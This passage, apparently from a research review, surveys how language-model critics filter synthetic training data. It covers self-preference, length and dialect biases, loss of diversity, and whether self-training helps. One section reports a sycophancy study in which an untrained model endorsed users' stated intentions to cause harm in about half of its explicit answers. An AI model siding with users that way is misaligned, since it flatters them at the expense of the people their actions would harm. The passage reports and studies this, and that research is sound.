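The baseline may have inflated GPT-5's ratio of 20, since strong models make subtler mistakes. Pombal and colleagues tested this by comparing GPT-5 with one other model at a time, using only tests that both models' programs had failed. The ratio was 5.5 (3.1–12.8) against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12.3 (6.5–39.0) against Qwen3 235B. Some of the original figure came from the choice of comparison, but a large effect remained. Matching on failed tests is imperfect, because two programs can fail the same test for different reasons, and one bug may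 be harder to see than the other.

### Blind scores and authorship labels

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tried to remove writing style from the comparison. Ten models each chose 20 story ideas from the same list of 200, and repeated the task 30 times. The list's wording was fixed, so a critic could not recognise a model by its prose. A simple classifier could still identify the model from its choices half the time, compared with 10 per cent by chance.

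The same ten models then scored each set of ideas from 1 to 7, without being told which model had chosen it. Kimi K2.6 rated its own sets 1.09 points higher than other models' sets, but most of the other critics also rated Kimi's sets highly. The researchers therefore adjusted for the quality of each model's choices and the strictness of each critic. They also excluded two critics that gave nearly every set one of two adjacent scores. After these changes, the average self-preference was 0.003 points, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.05 to 0.06.

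An analysis that kept all ten critics and let the effect vary by critic also found no significant average effect. But the estimated spread between critics was 0.41 to 0.63 points, depending on the quality being scored, so some critics may have favoured their own choices while others marked theirs down.

In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues described each set to the critic either as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model", sometimes falsely. The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points, whether or not the critic had chosen the ideas itself. All ten critics gave higher scores under the "own" label. Average scores were about 4.9 with the "own" label and 4.5 with the other, so a filter with a pass mark of 4.7 could accept or reject the same text depending on the label.

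The labels also affected scores for full research proposals. The "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points on a 10-point scale, though it lowered the feasibility score by 0.12. Developers can avoid this source of bias by leaving authorship out of the critic's prompt.

Hiding authorship may not stop critics from favouring their own answers when they see complete prose. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being told who wrote them. On average, critics ranked their own answer 1.22 positions higher (1.18–1.26) than the other critics ranked it, and all eight did this. Revealing the models' names reduced the effect by 0.09 positions.

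### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from definitions. Chae and colleagues report an average over critics, in which opposite biases can cancel, whereas the rubric study reports a result for each critic. Chae and colleagues also removed differences in wording, so their experiment would not detect any preference a critic has for phrasing that resembles its own. Such a preference would still affect a filter for ordinary text.

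Ansari and colleagues used other critics' rankings as the standard, so their measure includes differences of taste. A model that favours thorough answers may both write them and rank them highly, and human doctors might agree with that ranking. Whether this counts as self-preference depends on whether quality is defined by other models' rankings, people's judgements or an exact check.

GPT-oss-120B strongly favoured its own code, but *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) found no self-preference when the model judged its own summaries. Its preference for them stayed within 1.5 percentage points of the other critics' preference.

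Claude Sonnet 4.5 also favoured its own code, but on general requests it had the strongest bias against itself of the 20 models tested in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026). A critic's self-preference on one task is therefore a poor guide to its behaviour on another. Yang, Hu and colleagues paired each critic's answer with one that two other models had scored as equally good. To allow for each critic's general habits, they compared its choices with those it made between two other models' answers. Eight critics favoured themselves, nine favoured others and three showed no clear bias.

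The effect of labels is also unresolved. In one study, critics gave a text a higher score when told it was their own, but in the other, showing them model names slightly reduced self-preference. This may be because a model does not connect a product name with itself, but the studies also used different models, tasks and scoring methods.

### Length, confident tone and cited authority

Critics can also favour features that have nothing to do with authorship. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) distinguish this kind of bias from ordinary error, such as missing a false statement for lack of knowledge. A critic is biased if its verdict changes when an irrelevant feature of the text changes but the quality does not.

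They started with pairs of answers in which people had chosen the better one. A model rewrote the worse answer to make it longer, more confident or richer in citations, and removed the same feature from the better answer. A second model checked that the better answer was still better. The table shows how often a critic that had first chosen correctly switched to the worse answer.

| Critic | Length | Confident tone | Cited authority |
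|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 5.9% | 3.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5% | 11.6% | 10.6% |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 10.3% | 5.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0% | 35.3% | 28.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 12.5% | 7.0% | 3.5% |

Length had the largest effect on all five. But some of the switches may be random. Over all 12 biases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet switched from right to wrong 384 times and from wrong to right 291 times. GPT-3.5 Turbo's switches were far more one-sided, with 1,087 from right to wrong and 118 from wrong to right. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so these rates may not apply to newer critics.

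The Skywork model shows these biases even though it scores each answer separately, so they do not depend on a direct comparison. In a filter, greater length or a more confident tone could raise a bad text's score just enough for it to pass.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one test of four older model families, 55.4 per cent of verdicts changed when two answers swapped places. A filter that judges one text at a time avoids this problem, but the order of items within its prompt could still matter, so Chae and colleagues shuffled both the story ideas and the scoring criteria.

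Length can also be mistaken for self-preference, or add to it. When Pombal and colleagues grouped critics' own programs by length, the self-preference ratio was 0.90 for the shortest quarter and 5.32 for the longest. They suggest that longer outputs are harder to evaluate.

### What an unrelated critic fixes

Using a critic from another family removes the extra credit that a model gives its own text, but using a different model from the same family may not. GPT-oss-120B was even more lenient with GPT-5's failed code than with its own, with a ratio of 8.95 (7.76–10.29).

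Awuni and colleagues found the same tendency in four families even though no critic judged its own text. The Qwen critic, for example, gave Qwen answers 62.0 per cent of its support when comparing them with other families' answers, while the other critics gave them 54.4 per cent on average. The extra support ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points across the families, and controlling for human judgements of quality did not reduce it. Much of it was associated with how predictable the wording was to the critic. A critic from another family may therefore still favour text that resembles its own, and models from different families may be partly related if they share training data.

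Using a critic from a different model family also does not remove general leniency, length bias or errors that many critics share, and it can make the filter worse. On code, GPT-5 accepted 38.0 per cent of its own failures, while Llama 4 Maverick accepted 57.9 per cent of the failures of models unrelated to it. If Maverick accepted GPT-5's failures at that rate, replacing GPT-5 with Maverick as the critic would remove the self-preference but let through about 50 per cent more bad results. At its average of 16.6 per cent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would let through fewer than half as many as GPT-5. Both critics' acceptance rates may be higher on GPT-5's subtler mistakes.

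## How filtering changes the mix of texts

A critic that favours some kinds of text can distort a collection even if it accepts no bad texts. Suppose a generator writes 1,000 texts in each of two styles, all of them good. The critic accepts 95 per cent of the first style and 70 per cent of the second, which leaves 950 and 700 texts. The second style's share falls from 50 per cent of the candidates to 42 per cent of the accepted texts (700 / 1,650). Purity is 100 per cent before and after filtering, so measuring it would not reveal this change.

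As with good and bad texts, filtering multiplies the odds of the second style by the ratio of the acceptance rates, 0.70 / 0.95, or about 0.74. At these rates, if the second style made up 10 per cent of candidates, it would make up 7.6 per cent of the accepted set. If developers trained a new generator on that set and filtered again, the share could keep falling.

Filtering can remove good texts for several reasons. The critic may make more mistakes on some styles, dialects or languages. A form may be so rare that a few rejections remove it altogether. The program may also give up on a prompt after several failed attempts, which removes the hardest prompts.

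### Dialects

Researchers can isolate a critic's error by giving it pairs of texts that mean the same thing. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models this way. Reward models score answers and can serve as critics. The researchers took 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and used fixed rules to rewrite the prompts and answers in African American English. The better answer should still have scored higher, but accuracy fell for all 17 models, by an average of 4 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. When a prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, one model scored a refusal higher in mainstream English but scored an answer that gave a PIN higher in African American English.

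The researchers also compared the scores directly, because lower accuracy does not show which dialect a filter would favour. All 17 models scored the mainstream versions higher than the machine-rewritten African American English versions. But on 2,365 pairs written by people, six models favoured mainstream English, nine favoured African American English and two showed no clear preference. Awkward rewriting may explain part of the difference, because speakers of the dialect had rated text from the same rewriting tools at only 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness. The human-written pairs also lacked the prompts that reward models normally receive.

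*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) used the set of 2,019 tweets that most of those human-written pairs come from, and found a more consistent result. Three language models rated the tweets from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence, politeness and articulation. They rated the African American versions more negatively, and the gap grew when they saw both versions together. A filter that judges one text at a time therefore reduces the gap but doesn't remove it. The two studies used different models, but their results probably also differ because of what the models were asked. Asking whether a text is articulate invites a judgement about dialect in a way that asking whether it contains computer code does not.

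Telling the critic to ignore dialect may not be enough. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that all six open-weight models tested favoured standard English, even when the user wrote in African American English. Sentence structure triggered this preference most strongly. Adjusting the models' internal activations reduced it more than prompt instructions did. Kondapally and colleagues also found that the benefit of such instructions varied from run to run.

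### The case of Welsh

Rejection rates can differ even more between languages. Anikina, Cegin and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Evaluation of LLM Data Generation Strategies for Low-Resource Languages*, had four open models write training texts for small classifiers in 11 languages. Each model then rejected any of its own texts that it judged not to fit the label. The table shows the share each model rejected when the task was to write sentences on a given topic.

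| Language | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 13.1% | 3.3% | 4.4% | 0.6% |
| German | 17.3% | 8.9% | 11.6% | 0.7% |
| Telugu | 17.4% | 11.0% | 9.4% | 0.1% |
| Swahili | 29.7% | 13.9% | 32.9% | 1.7% |
| Welsh | 65.4% | 37.3% | 55.4% | 2.3% |

The study trained a separate classifier for each language on equal numbers of texts, so these rejections did not reduce the amount of Welsh, but they would have in a shared multilingual dataset. If Gemma 3 4B wrote equal numbers of English and Welsh texts and filtered them at these rates, Welsh would make up 28 per cent of the accepted set, compared with just under 50 per cent for Llama 3 70B.

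A high rejection rate may mean that the texts are worse or that the critic judges them less accurately. Gemma 3 4B accepted 34.6 per cent of its Welsh texts. A perfect critic would accept that share if 34.6 per cent of the texts were good. But the rate would be the same if 85 per cent were good and the critic rejected 60 per cent of the good texts and 96 per cent of the bad ones.

Some evidence suggests that filtering removes worse texts. Anikina and colleagues read rejected examples and found ungrammatical sentences, text in the wrong language and sentences only loosely related to the label. Filtering also improved the Welsh topic classifier trained on Gemma 3 4B's texts, raising its F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy, out of 100) from 38.5 to 57.7.

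Llama 3 8B rejected 55.4 per cent of its Welsh topic sentences, but filtering raised the classifier's score only from 66.5 to 69.8. Its unfiltered texts were already nearly as useful as those of Llama 3 70B, which scored 70.5, so much of what the smaller model rejected may have been usable. None of these scores is firm evidence, however, because even large differences can evidently arise by chance. In the Welsh sentiment task, the score for Llama 3 70B fell from 59.4 to 34.6 with filtering, although the model had rejected nothing.

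Because each model judged only its own texts, the study cannot separate the two explanations. It would help to have all four models judge each other's texts. The texts would be the more likely cause if all four rejected most of Gemma 3 4B's Welsh, while the critic would be the more likely cause if Gemma 3 4B rejected most Welsh from every source. The models could still make the same errors, so Welsh speakers would also need to label a random sample that included rejected texts.

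An easier test could use the real sentences from the topic dataset, which comes from a translation corpus. A researcher could give the critic the English sentences and their Welsh translations, all with the correct labels. If the translations were sound, any extra rejections of Welsh would be the critic's mistakes. However, this would only measure the critic's errors on human writing, and the critic might treat generated Welsh differently.

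### Rare forms

Filtering can make a rare form disappear from a collection entirely. Suppose a generator writes 1,000 life stories, and each has a 1 in 500 chance of being written as a series of letters. Without a filter, the chance that the collection contains no such story is 14 per cent. If the critic accepts only half of the stories written as letters, the chance rises to 37 per cent. Developers can give extra weight to a form that has become less common only if the collection still contains examples of it.

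Researchers ran into a similar problem before they used language models as critics. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator competes with a discriminator, a model trained to tell generated text from real text. Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Language GANs Falling Short* that many papers on text GANs had reported better quality but ignored a loss of diversity. A model could get a perfect score on one popular measure by repeating a single good sentence.

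They showed that these scores were misleading by lowering an ordinary language model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. On a synthetic test in which lower scores were better, the best GAN in their comparison scored 6.91. The ordinary model scored 9.40 at its normal temperature and 4.58 at a temperature near zero, where a model writes practically the same sentence every time.

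Caccia and colleagues also described a rejection filter that discards sentences whose probability under the generator falls below a threshold. A higher threshold gives better sentences but less variety, because it removes improbable sentences whether they are bad or just unusual. They noted that the discriminator could also be used for rejection, much as language-model critics are today. A language-model critic has no explicit rule against improbable text, but Awuni and colleagues found that critics' preferences were associated with wording that was predictable to them, and such a preference would also disfavor rare forms.

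### Hard prompts

If the program retries each prompt until the critic accepts a text, every prompt contributes one text and the mix of prompts stays the same. If it drops a prompt after K failed attempts, the prompt contributes a text with probability 1 − (1 − a)^K, where a is the chance that the critic accepts each candidate.

The table shows what happens to two equal groups of prompts when candidates for the first group pass 95 per cent of the time. The last three columns give the second group's share of the accepted set.

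| Second group's acceptance rate | One attempt | Up to five attempts | Until accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 42% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 24% | 45% | 50% |
| 10% | 10% | 29% | 50% |
| 2% | 2% | 9% | 50% |

With five attempts each, prompts whose candidates pass 95 per cent of the time and those whose candidates pass 70 per cent of the time are almost equally likely to yield an accepted text, but the extra attempts help little when candidates seldom pass. The collection loses these prompts whether they are hard for the generator or the critic wrongly rejects good answers to them.

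*Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes this issue in training data for mathematics and addresses it with more attempts at harder problems. The program makes two attempts at every problem, then 10 at each unsolved problem, then 100 at each one that remains unsolved. A problem that the generator solves on average once in 50 attempts has a 4 per cent chance of yielding a solution in the first round and a 90 per cent chance over all three. As with other retries, the extra attempts can lower purity.

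A program can also keep a prompt whose tries are all rejected and use a fallback. The system in *Easier to Judge than to Find* (2026) draws random sets of worked examples to put in a prompt until a judge model accepts one or the tries run out. Queries it predicted would be easy often needed only one or two tries. Of those it predicted would be hard, 14.3 per cent in one test and 28.6 per cent in another used up all their tries. For these, the system used another choice of examples, so it lost no queries.

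Resampling each prompt until a text is accepted preserves the mix of prompts, but not the mix of texts each prompt produces. If the same prompt can produce either of the two styles in the opening example, the first accepted text will still be in the second style only 42 per cent of the time. The same limit applies to the redrawn answers in Kang and colleagues' life stories.

### When dropped prompts affect a comparison

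Dropping prompts can also distort a comparison of several models, because each model may lose different prompts. In *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained models to be less sycophantic, or less ready to side with the user. Their method, PlurPO, teaches a model to prefer answers that simulated versions of everyone affected would find acceptable.

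Before each answer was scored, a critic checked whether it engaged with the user's message, regardless of the answer's quality. Rejected answers were resampled, and a prompt was discarded after five failures. Models that relied on special prompts, without further training, often failed this check.

One test consisted of 1,000 statements of intent to cause harm, which a model should never endorse. The reported sample sizes and confidence intervals imply that the untrained model lost about 25 of these prompts and the PlurPO model lost none. Perspective-shift, a method that rewrites the user's message in the third person before answering, lost roughly 280.

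The score for perspective-shift therefore covers about 720 prompts, but only about 125 of the answers counted, because the endorsement rate leaves out answers that take no explicit position. The missing prompts outnumber the counted answers by more than two to one, so they could change this method's score considerably.

The comparison with the untrained model is much more reliable. That model endorsed the harmful action in 52.3 per cent of its 153 explicit answers, while PlurPO did so in 2.8 per cent of its 855. Even if all 25 missing prompts had produced explicit criticism, the untrained model's rate would have been about 45 per cent.

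Leaving out neutral answers affects this comparison more than dropping prompts does. Explicit endorsements fell from about 8 per cent to 2 per cent of all scored answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues have a reason to exclude neutral answers, which users may take as approval, but the size of the improvement differs greatly between the two measures.

It is fairer to drop a prompt for every model or for none. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared answers from 18 models after removing irrelevant and incomplete ones. They kept only the 279 of 300 prompts for which every model had at least 30 valid answers. The remaining prompts may be easier than the original set, but they are the same for every model.

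### Diversity before and after filtering

Few studies report a diversity score for the same candidates before and after a language-model filter. *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data* comes close by giving the counts for four types of question in the German law dataset.

| Type of question | Before | After | Kept | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About one provision | 12,048 | 9,993 | 83% | 37.9% | 41.8% |
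| In a client's words | 12,194 | 8,986 | 74% | 38.4% | 37.6% |
| Realistic scenario | 7,094 | 4,485 | 63% | 22.3% | 18.8% |
| Several provisions | 441 | 441 | 100% | 1.4% | 1.8% |

By count, rejections were concentrated in the first two types, as the paper says, but the critic rejected a larger share of scenario questions than of any other type. Nobody reports labelling the rejected questions, so the scenario questions may have deserved rejection. The higher rate may also reflect the critic's instructions to be "strict and literal" and to reject answers containing anything not stated in the law. That rule could count against answers that apply the law to an invented situation.

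The critic rejected a quarter of all questions but none of the 441 questions of the rarest type, so that type's share grew. Filtering therefore does not always remove rare types, but the critic may have tested these questions less strictly than the others.

A fall in measured diversity is not always a loss either, because bad texts can be very varied. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) therefore counts only valid texts:

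effective diversity = number of distinct valid texts / number of texts generated.

Suppose a generator writes 100 texts. Sixty are valid but express only 30 different ideas, and the other 40 are nonsense, each different from the rest, which makes 70 distinct items. A perfect filter keeps only the 60 valid texts, with their 30 ideas, so the share of distinct items falls from 70 to 50 per cent. Effective diversity, measured against all 100 texts, stays at 30 per cent because every valid idea survives. If the critic wrongly rejected every version of five ideas, effective diversity would fall to 25 per cent.

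This measure works only if the test of validity is separate from the filter's critic. If the same critic is used for both, the five lost ideas will count as invalid from the start, so effective diversity will be 25 per cent before and after filtering, and the measure will not show the loss.

The measured effect of filtering also depends on how researchers compare texts. Many use embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and treat texts with similar numbers as alike. Qiu and colleagues had people rate 90 pairs of answers for similarity of meaning and of form. Embedding similarity had a correlation of 0.42 with the ratings for meaning but only 0.14 with those for form, and the latter was not statistically significant. An embedding score could therefore barely change even if a filter removed a dialect or a style of writing.

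Rewriting flawed texts may preserve more variety than rejecting them. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) used a model to rewrite the toxic passages of an existing dataset, then compared 10,000 texts from each version. The rewritten set was slightly more diverse than the original and much more diverse than a set of fully synthetic conversations. Much of the variety came from the real source texts, and the study did not compare rewriting with discarding the toxic texts.

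A developer's usual tests may not reveal the harm from lost diversity. *SPARQ* (2025) selected training problems for quality, for diversity or for both. Selecting for quality improved results on problems like those in the training data, while selecting for diversity improved results on unfamiliar ones. Selecting for both worked best. A developer who tests only on familiar problems could therefore conclude that a strict quality filter had done no harm.

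### Properties of the whole set

A critic that evaluates one text at a time cannot detect that a collection is repetitive or one-sided. If a generator writes 1,000 believable life stories that are all about nurses, the critic should accept the last for the same reasons as the first, even though the collection as a whole is implausible.

Showing the critic several texts at once reduces repetition a little. The critic for the German law dataset received up to five question-and-answer pairs about the same provision and rejected duplicates among them, but it could not detect repetition across provisions.

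To judge variety across a whole collection, a program has to compare each candidate with the texts it has already accepted. Greenstein, Karnin and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents*, did this for requests to software tools. Their score for a candidate c, given the accepted set E, is

D(c; E) = D(E with c added) − D(E),

where D measures the diversity of a set. If D counts different cities and E already contains requests about Paris and London, another request about Paris adds 0 and one about Oslo adds 1. A critic might find both requests equally valid. In each round, the program therefore applies the validity filter and the diversity score separately, and keeps the highest-scoring candidates among those that pass.

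On a standard test of tool use, a model trained on this data was about 7 percentage points more accurate than models trained on equal amounts of data from two earlier methods. The comparison covers the whole method, so it does not show how much variety the validity filter removed. More diversity was not always better, because varying the details of every tool call in a multi-step request made too many of the combinations implausible. The researchers therefore varied only one call per request.

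Rejection can also correct a known imbalance, but only if the critic has information about the whole distribution, which an ordinary acceptance criterion doesn't provide. Suppose a model that should simulate a fair coin outputs "heads" 70 per cent of the time. Classical rejection sampling would keep every "tails" and a random three sevenths of the "heads", which leaves equal numbers of each, even though nothing is wrong with the rejected answers themselves. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) gives a language model one sample, a description of the distribution that produced it and a description of the target distribution, and has the model decide whether to accept the sample.

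In the opening example, a developer could restore the balance between the two styles after filtering by randomly discarding 250 of the 950 accepted texts in the first style, leaving 700 of each. This would waste good texts, and it would work only if the developer knew which styles to count.

Some imbalances are hard to find even when someone looks for them. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, found that models could acquire a social bias from a collection of training texts even though every text had passed a keyword filter and a language-model judge.

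## Training on accepted text, once and repeatedly

Developers who train a model on accepted text usually want it to do better than the model that wrote the text. When one model does both the writing and the judging, a simple argument suggests that this is impossible:

1. The critic knows no more than the generator.
2. Filtering adds only what the critic knows.
3. Training on the accepted text therefore adds nothing.

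This is the circularity argument. If it is sound, it applies to a hundred rounds of filtering and training as well as to one.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, connect this worry to the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which implies that self-training cannot create information that the model does not already contain. They accept this limit but argue that self-training can still improve the model, because a model may contain knowledge that seldom appears in its output.

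Suppose a model answers 100 questions, choosing each answer at random from several candidates. On 70 questions, it gives the right answer 40 per cent of the time and each wrong answer at most 20 per cent of the time. On the other 30, it gives one particular wrong answer 40 per cent of the time and the right answer 20 per cent of the time. A single attempt is therefore right 34 per cent of the time. If a filter keeps only the model's most common answer to each question, 70 per cent of the kept answers are right, and a model trained on them could reach 70 per cent with one attempt, even though the process adds no new information. But its accuracy on the other 30 questions would fall from 20 per cent to zero, and a second round of filtering and training would change nothing.

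Huang and colleagues call this process "sharpening". To test it, they drew 50 answers per question from each of seven models on six tasks and kept the answer the model gave the highest probability. This often beat the usual method of choosing the most probable next token at each step. Fine-tuning on the selected answers also improved results in the cases they tried. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) found a similar effect with majority voting. On three test sets, a model's most common answer was right more often than a single attempt.

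The second premise is also weaker than it looks, because information can enter the loop from outside the critic. People write the acceptance criterion and choose the prompts, and some critics, such as the one in *Interlock*, can run programs before accepting or rejecting a text.

### When judging is easier than writing

The first premise treats knowledge as a single quantity, but a model may be better at recognising a good answer than at producing one. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this difference as the generation-verification gap:

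gap = average quality after filtering − average quality before filtering.

If each answer is either right or wrong, the gap is purity minus the original share of right answers. The strict critic from the earlier examples raises the share from 60 to 92 per cent, so its gap is 32 percentage points.

Song and colleagues had models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families write 128 answers to each question and judge every answer once. On two sets of maths problems, the smallest models had a gap of zero or less with nearly every method of judging. Medium and large models had a positive gap when they reasoned before scoring. Larger models also removed a greater share of their errors.

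The gap almost disappeared on trivia. Qwen-2 72B answered 41 per cent of the questions correctly, and filtering its own answers raised that by less than one percentage point. On small sudoku puzzles, filtering raised the same model's accuracy from 9 to 26 per cent, while the smaller Qwen-2 models gained nothing. Checking a sudoku grid is much easier than filling one in, but the smaller models' failure shows that a critic must still have learned how to check.

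Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, report a more favourable result for factual knowledge. They taught eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to recognise correct answers before they could produce them. More training closed this gap in most cases, but later training on unrelated facts reopened it, because the models forgot how to produce the answers sooner than how to recognise them.

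This conflicts less with the trivia result than it seems to, because Davidson and colleagues showed the critic a correct answer and a wrong one, whereas Song and colleagues showed it only answers that the model had written. If a model can recognise the right answer but never writes it, filtering its output can't produce that answer.

Davidson and colleagues also found that models they retrained on a changed fact gave the new answer but still accepted both the old and the new one as correct. A critic in this state would let outdated text through the filter.

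Shared errors also limit the gap. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged the same wrong answers to questions about medical images, without knowing which model had written them. After adjustment for each critic's leniency and for how convincing each generator's errors were, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the critic had written it. This is the most harmful form of self-preference for a closed loop, because the filter most needs to catch the generator's own errors.

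Some of these errors are hard to see. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of critics on difficult maths, found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was worse at rejecting errors in its own solutions than in any other model's. But GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions, so not all of Gemini's difficulty came from judging its own work.

Self-checking can also make results worse. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), self-checking helped several models identify their correct answers to science questions better than the average token probability of each answer did. On a test of common misconceptions, its effect varied between models and was clearly harmful for one 8-billion-parameter model.

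However, judging and writing are related skills. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) trained three models only to judge their own solutions. On six benchmarks, these models solved problems about as well as models trained only to solve them, and sometimes better.

### How good the critic has to be

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, give an exact condition for one round of training. In their theory, a generator labels examples as belonging to one of two classes and gets some labels wrong. A critic accepts or rejects each labelled example, and a new linear classifier then trains on an unlimited supply of accepted ones. With t for the true acceptance rate and f for the false acceptance rate, as before, the new classifier becomes perfect if the generator's error rate is below

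1 / (1 + f/t).

Above that limit, the classifier learns the opposite of the right labels. The limit is 56 per cent for the lenient critic in the earlier examples (t = 0.96, f = 0.75) and 89 per cent for the strict one (t = 0.80, f = 0.10).

The generator's error rate is 1 − p, so the condition rearranges to tp > f(1 − p). Good accepted examples must therefore outnumber bad ones, which means purity must exceed 50 per cent.

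That is a very forgiving standard, and it depends on the set-up. With two possible labels and unlimited data, the correct labels outweigh the wrong ones, and the classifier outputs only the label it finds more likely. But a language model trained to imitate text also learns the errors, so if 30 per cent of the accepted explanations contain a mistake, a model that copies them faithfully will often make it too. Even in the simplified setting, limited data changed the result. In simulations with a weaker critic, training on about 10,000 accepted examples worked better than training on more.

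Feng and colleagues then tested the idea on a task with exact answers. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to calculate eigenvalues, which are numbers that describe a matrix. Its answers were within 1 per cent of the correct values in 20.2 per cent of test cases. When it produced 50 candidates for each case, at least one was right 60.4 per cent of the time. But when the model picked the candidate it rated most probable, accuracy was only 19.2 per cent. Unlike in the tasks that Huang and colleagues tested, the model's own probabilities did not reliably identify the correct candidates.

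New transformers trained on the unfiltered output did worse than the original, even with 10 million examples, 50 times as many as the original had. When an exact check removed the wrong answers, the new models were nearly twice as accurate as the original. Feng and colleagues also weakened the check by letting wrong answers through at random. The new models overtook the original when the check let through fewer than about 54 per cent of wrong answers. By the purity formula, only about a third of the accepted answers were right at that point, so the 50 per cent threshold did not hold exactly even for this task.

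### One round with language models

For a test closer to ordinary text, Feng and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B to summarise news articles, using one eighth of a dataset of 307,000. The model then wrote summaries for all the articles, and they compared four ways of choosing which to train on:

- the summaries closest in wording to those written by people
- those that a stronger, fine-tuned Llama-3 model found most probable
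- those that Llama-2 itself found most probable
- a random selection

Choosing generated summaries by their similarity to the human ones worked best. Training on only the best eighth of the generated summaries beat training on every human summary in the dataset. Training on the summaries Llama-2 itself chose produced a better model than the original. Llama-3's choices were about as good as random ones, although Llama-3 wrote better summaries.

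Llama-2's success does not answer the circularity argument, because new information came in with the prompts. Feng and colleagues point out that the generated data included articles the original model had not trained on. They also suggest that Llama-2 selected examples that were easy to learn. The experiment used probabilities as scores instead of asking the models for verdicts, so it does not measure how well an ordinary language-model critic performs.

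Other one-round studies compare a model's selection with a random one. In *From Procedures to Permissions*, training on GLM-5.2's selection worked better than training on a random selection. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on increasing amounts of data and found that DeepSeek-V3's choices generally worked better than random ones.

Even a critic that misses most harmful steps can improve training. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Claude Sonnet 4 marked steps in software agents' runs as unfit for training, but it caught only 28 per cent of the steps that people had labelled harmful. A model trained on successful runs alone resolved 30.9 per cent of issues in SWE-bench Verified. Adding failed runs without any marking reduced this to 28.5 per cent, while adding them without the steps the critic had marked raised it to 32.2 per cent. The gain over successful runs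 alone was small, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.4 to 2.3 points.

The most carefully matched recent comparison, *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), filters tasks instead of answers. An agent running Qwen3.8-27B judged 17,861 software tasks, each with a bug description, a set of tests and a reference fix. The agent could write wrong fixes and run the tests on them, and it found that the tests for 5,351 tasks would pass a plausible wrong fix. It accepted 7,500 tasks, including 1,233 whose descriptions it had rewritten.

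Liu and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train one 4-billion-parameter model on the accepted tasks and another on 7,500 rejected tasks from a matching mix of sources. The model trained on accepted tasks scored higher on SWE-bench Verified at all five points where they compared the two.

This is good evidence that the judge could tell better tasks from worse ones, but it exaggerates the benefit of filtering. Without filtering, a developer would train on a mixture of good and bad tasks, and 7,500 random tasks from this pool would have included about 3,150 that the judge accepted. The rewriting may also explain part of the gain, and Liu and colleagues ran most of their comparisons only once.

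Repairing rejected tasks worked well too. Liu and colleagues strengthened the tests for 4,889 of the tasks whose tests had accepted wrong fixes. A model trained with the stronger tests scored 59.1 per cent after 200 steps, while one trained on the same tasks with their original tests never scored above 55.5 per cent in 350 steps.

### When filtering does not help

A wider comparison in *Arctic-SWE* is less favourable. An earlier version of the 4-billion-parameter model, trained on unfiltered tasks from one of the three sources, scored 62.0 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, and the version trained on curated tasks scored 65.0. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, both scored 38.3, and on a second version of that benchmark the curated model scored slightly lower, at 59.7 against 60.5. The curated model did better on that version's Python tasks, at 68.1 against 64.8. All its training tasks were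 in Python, so the benefit of curation may be limited to that language. The two runs also differed in other settings, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the filter.

*OpenThoughts* (2025) compared many ways of building training data for reasoning, with DeepSeek-R1 writing the answers. None of the answer filters tested beat training on all the answers, but choosing the questions with a language model helped. The best method for code was to keep the questions that a model rated hardest, and the best for maths and science was to keep the questions that a model answered at greatest length. In maths and code, the best method improved average results by 4 to 6 per cent over a random choice of questions.

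Filtering answers may have achieved so little because the generator was already strong. If 97 per cent of answers are good, the strict critic raises the share among those kept to 99.6 per cent but discards a fifth of the good answers. Losing those may hurt training more than removing the errors helps. *OpenMMReasoner* (2025) reports a loss of this kind from two simpler filters, one based on the answer's length and the other on the question's estimated difficulty. Both lowered performance, which the paper attributes to less varied answers, and its final recipe kept all 583,000 examples.

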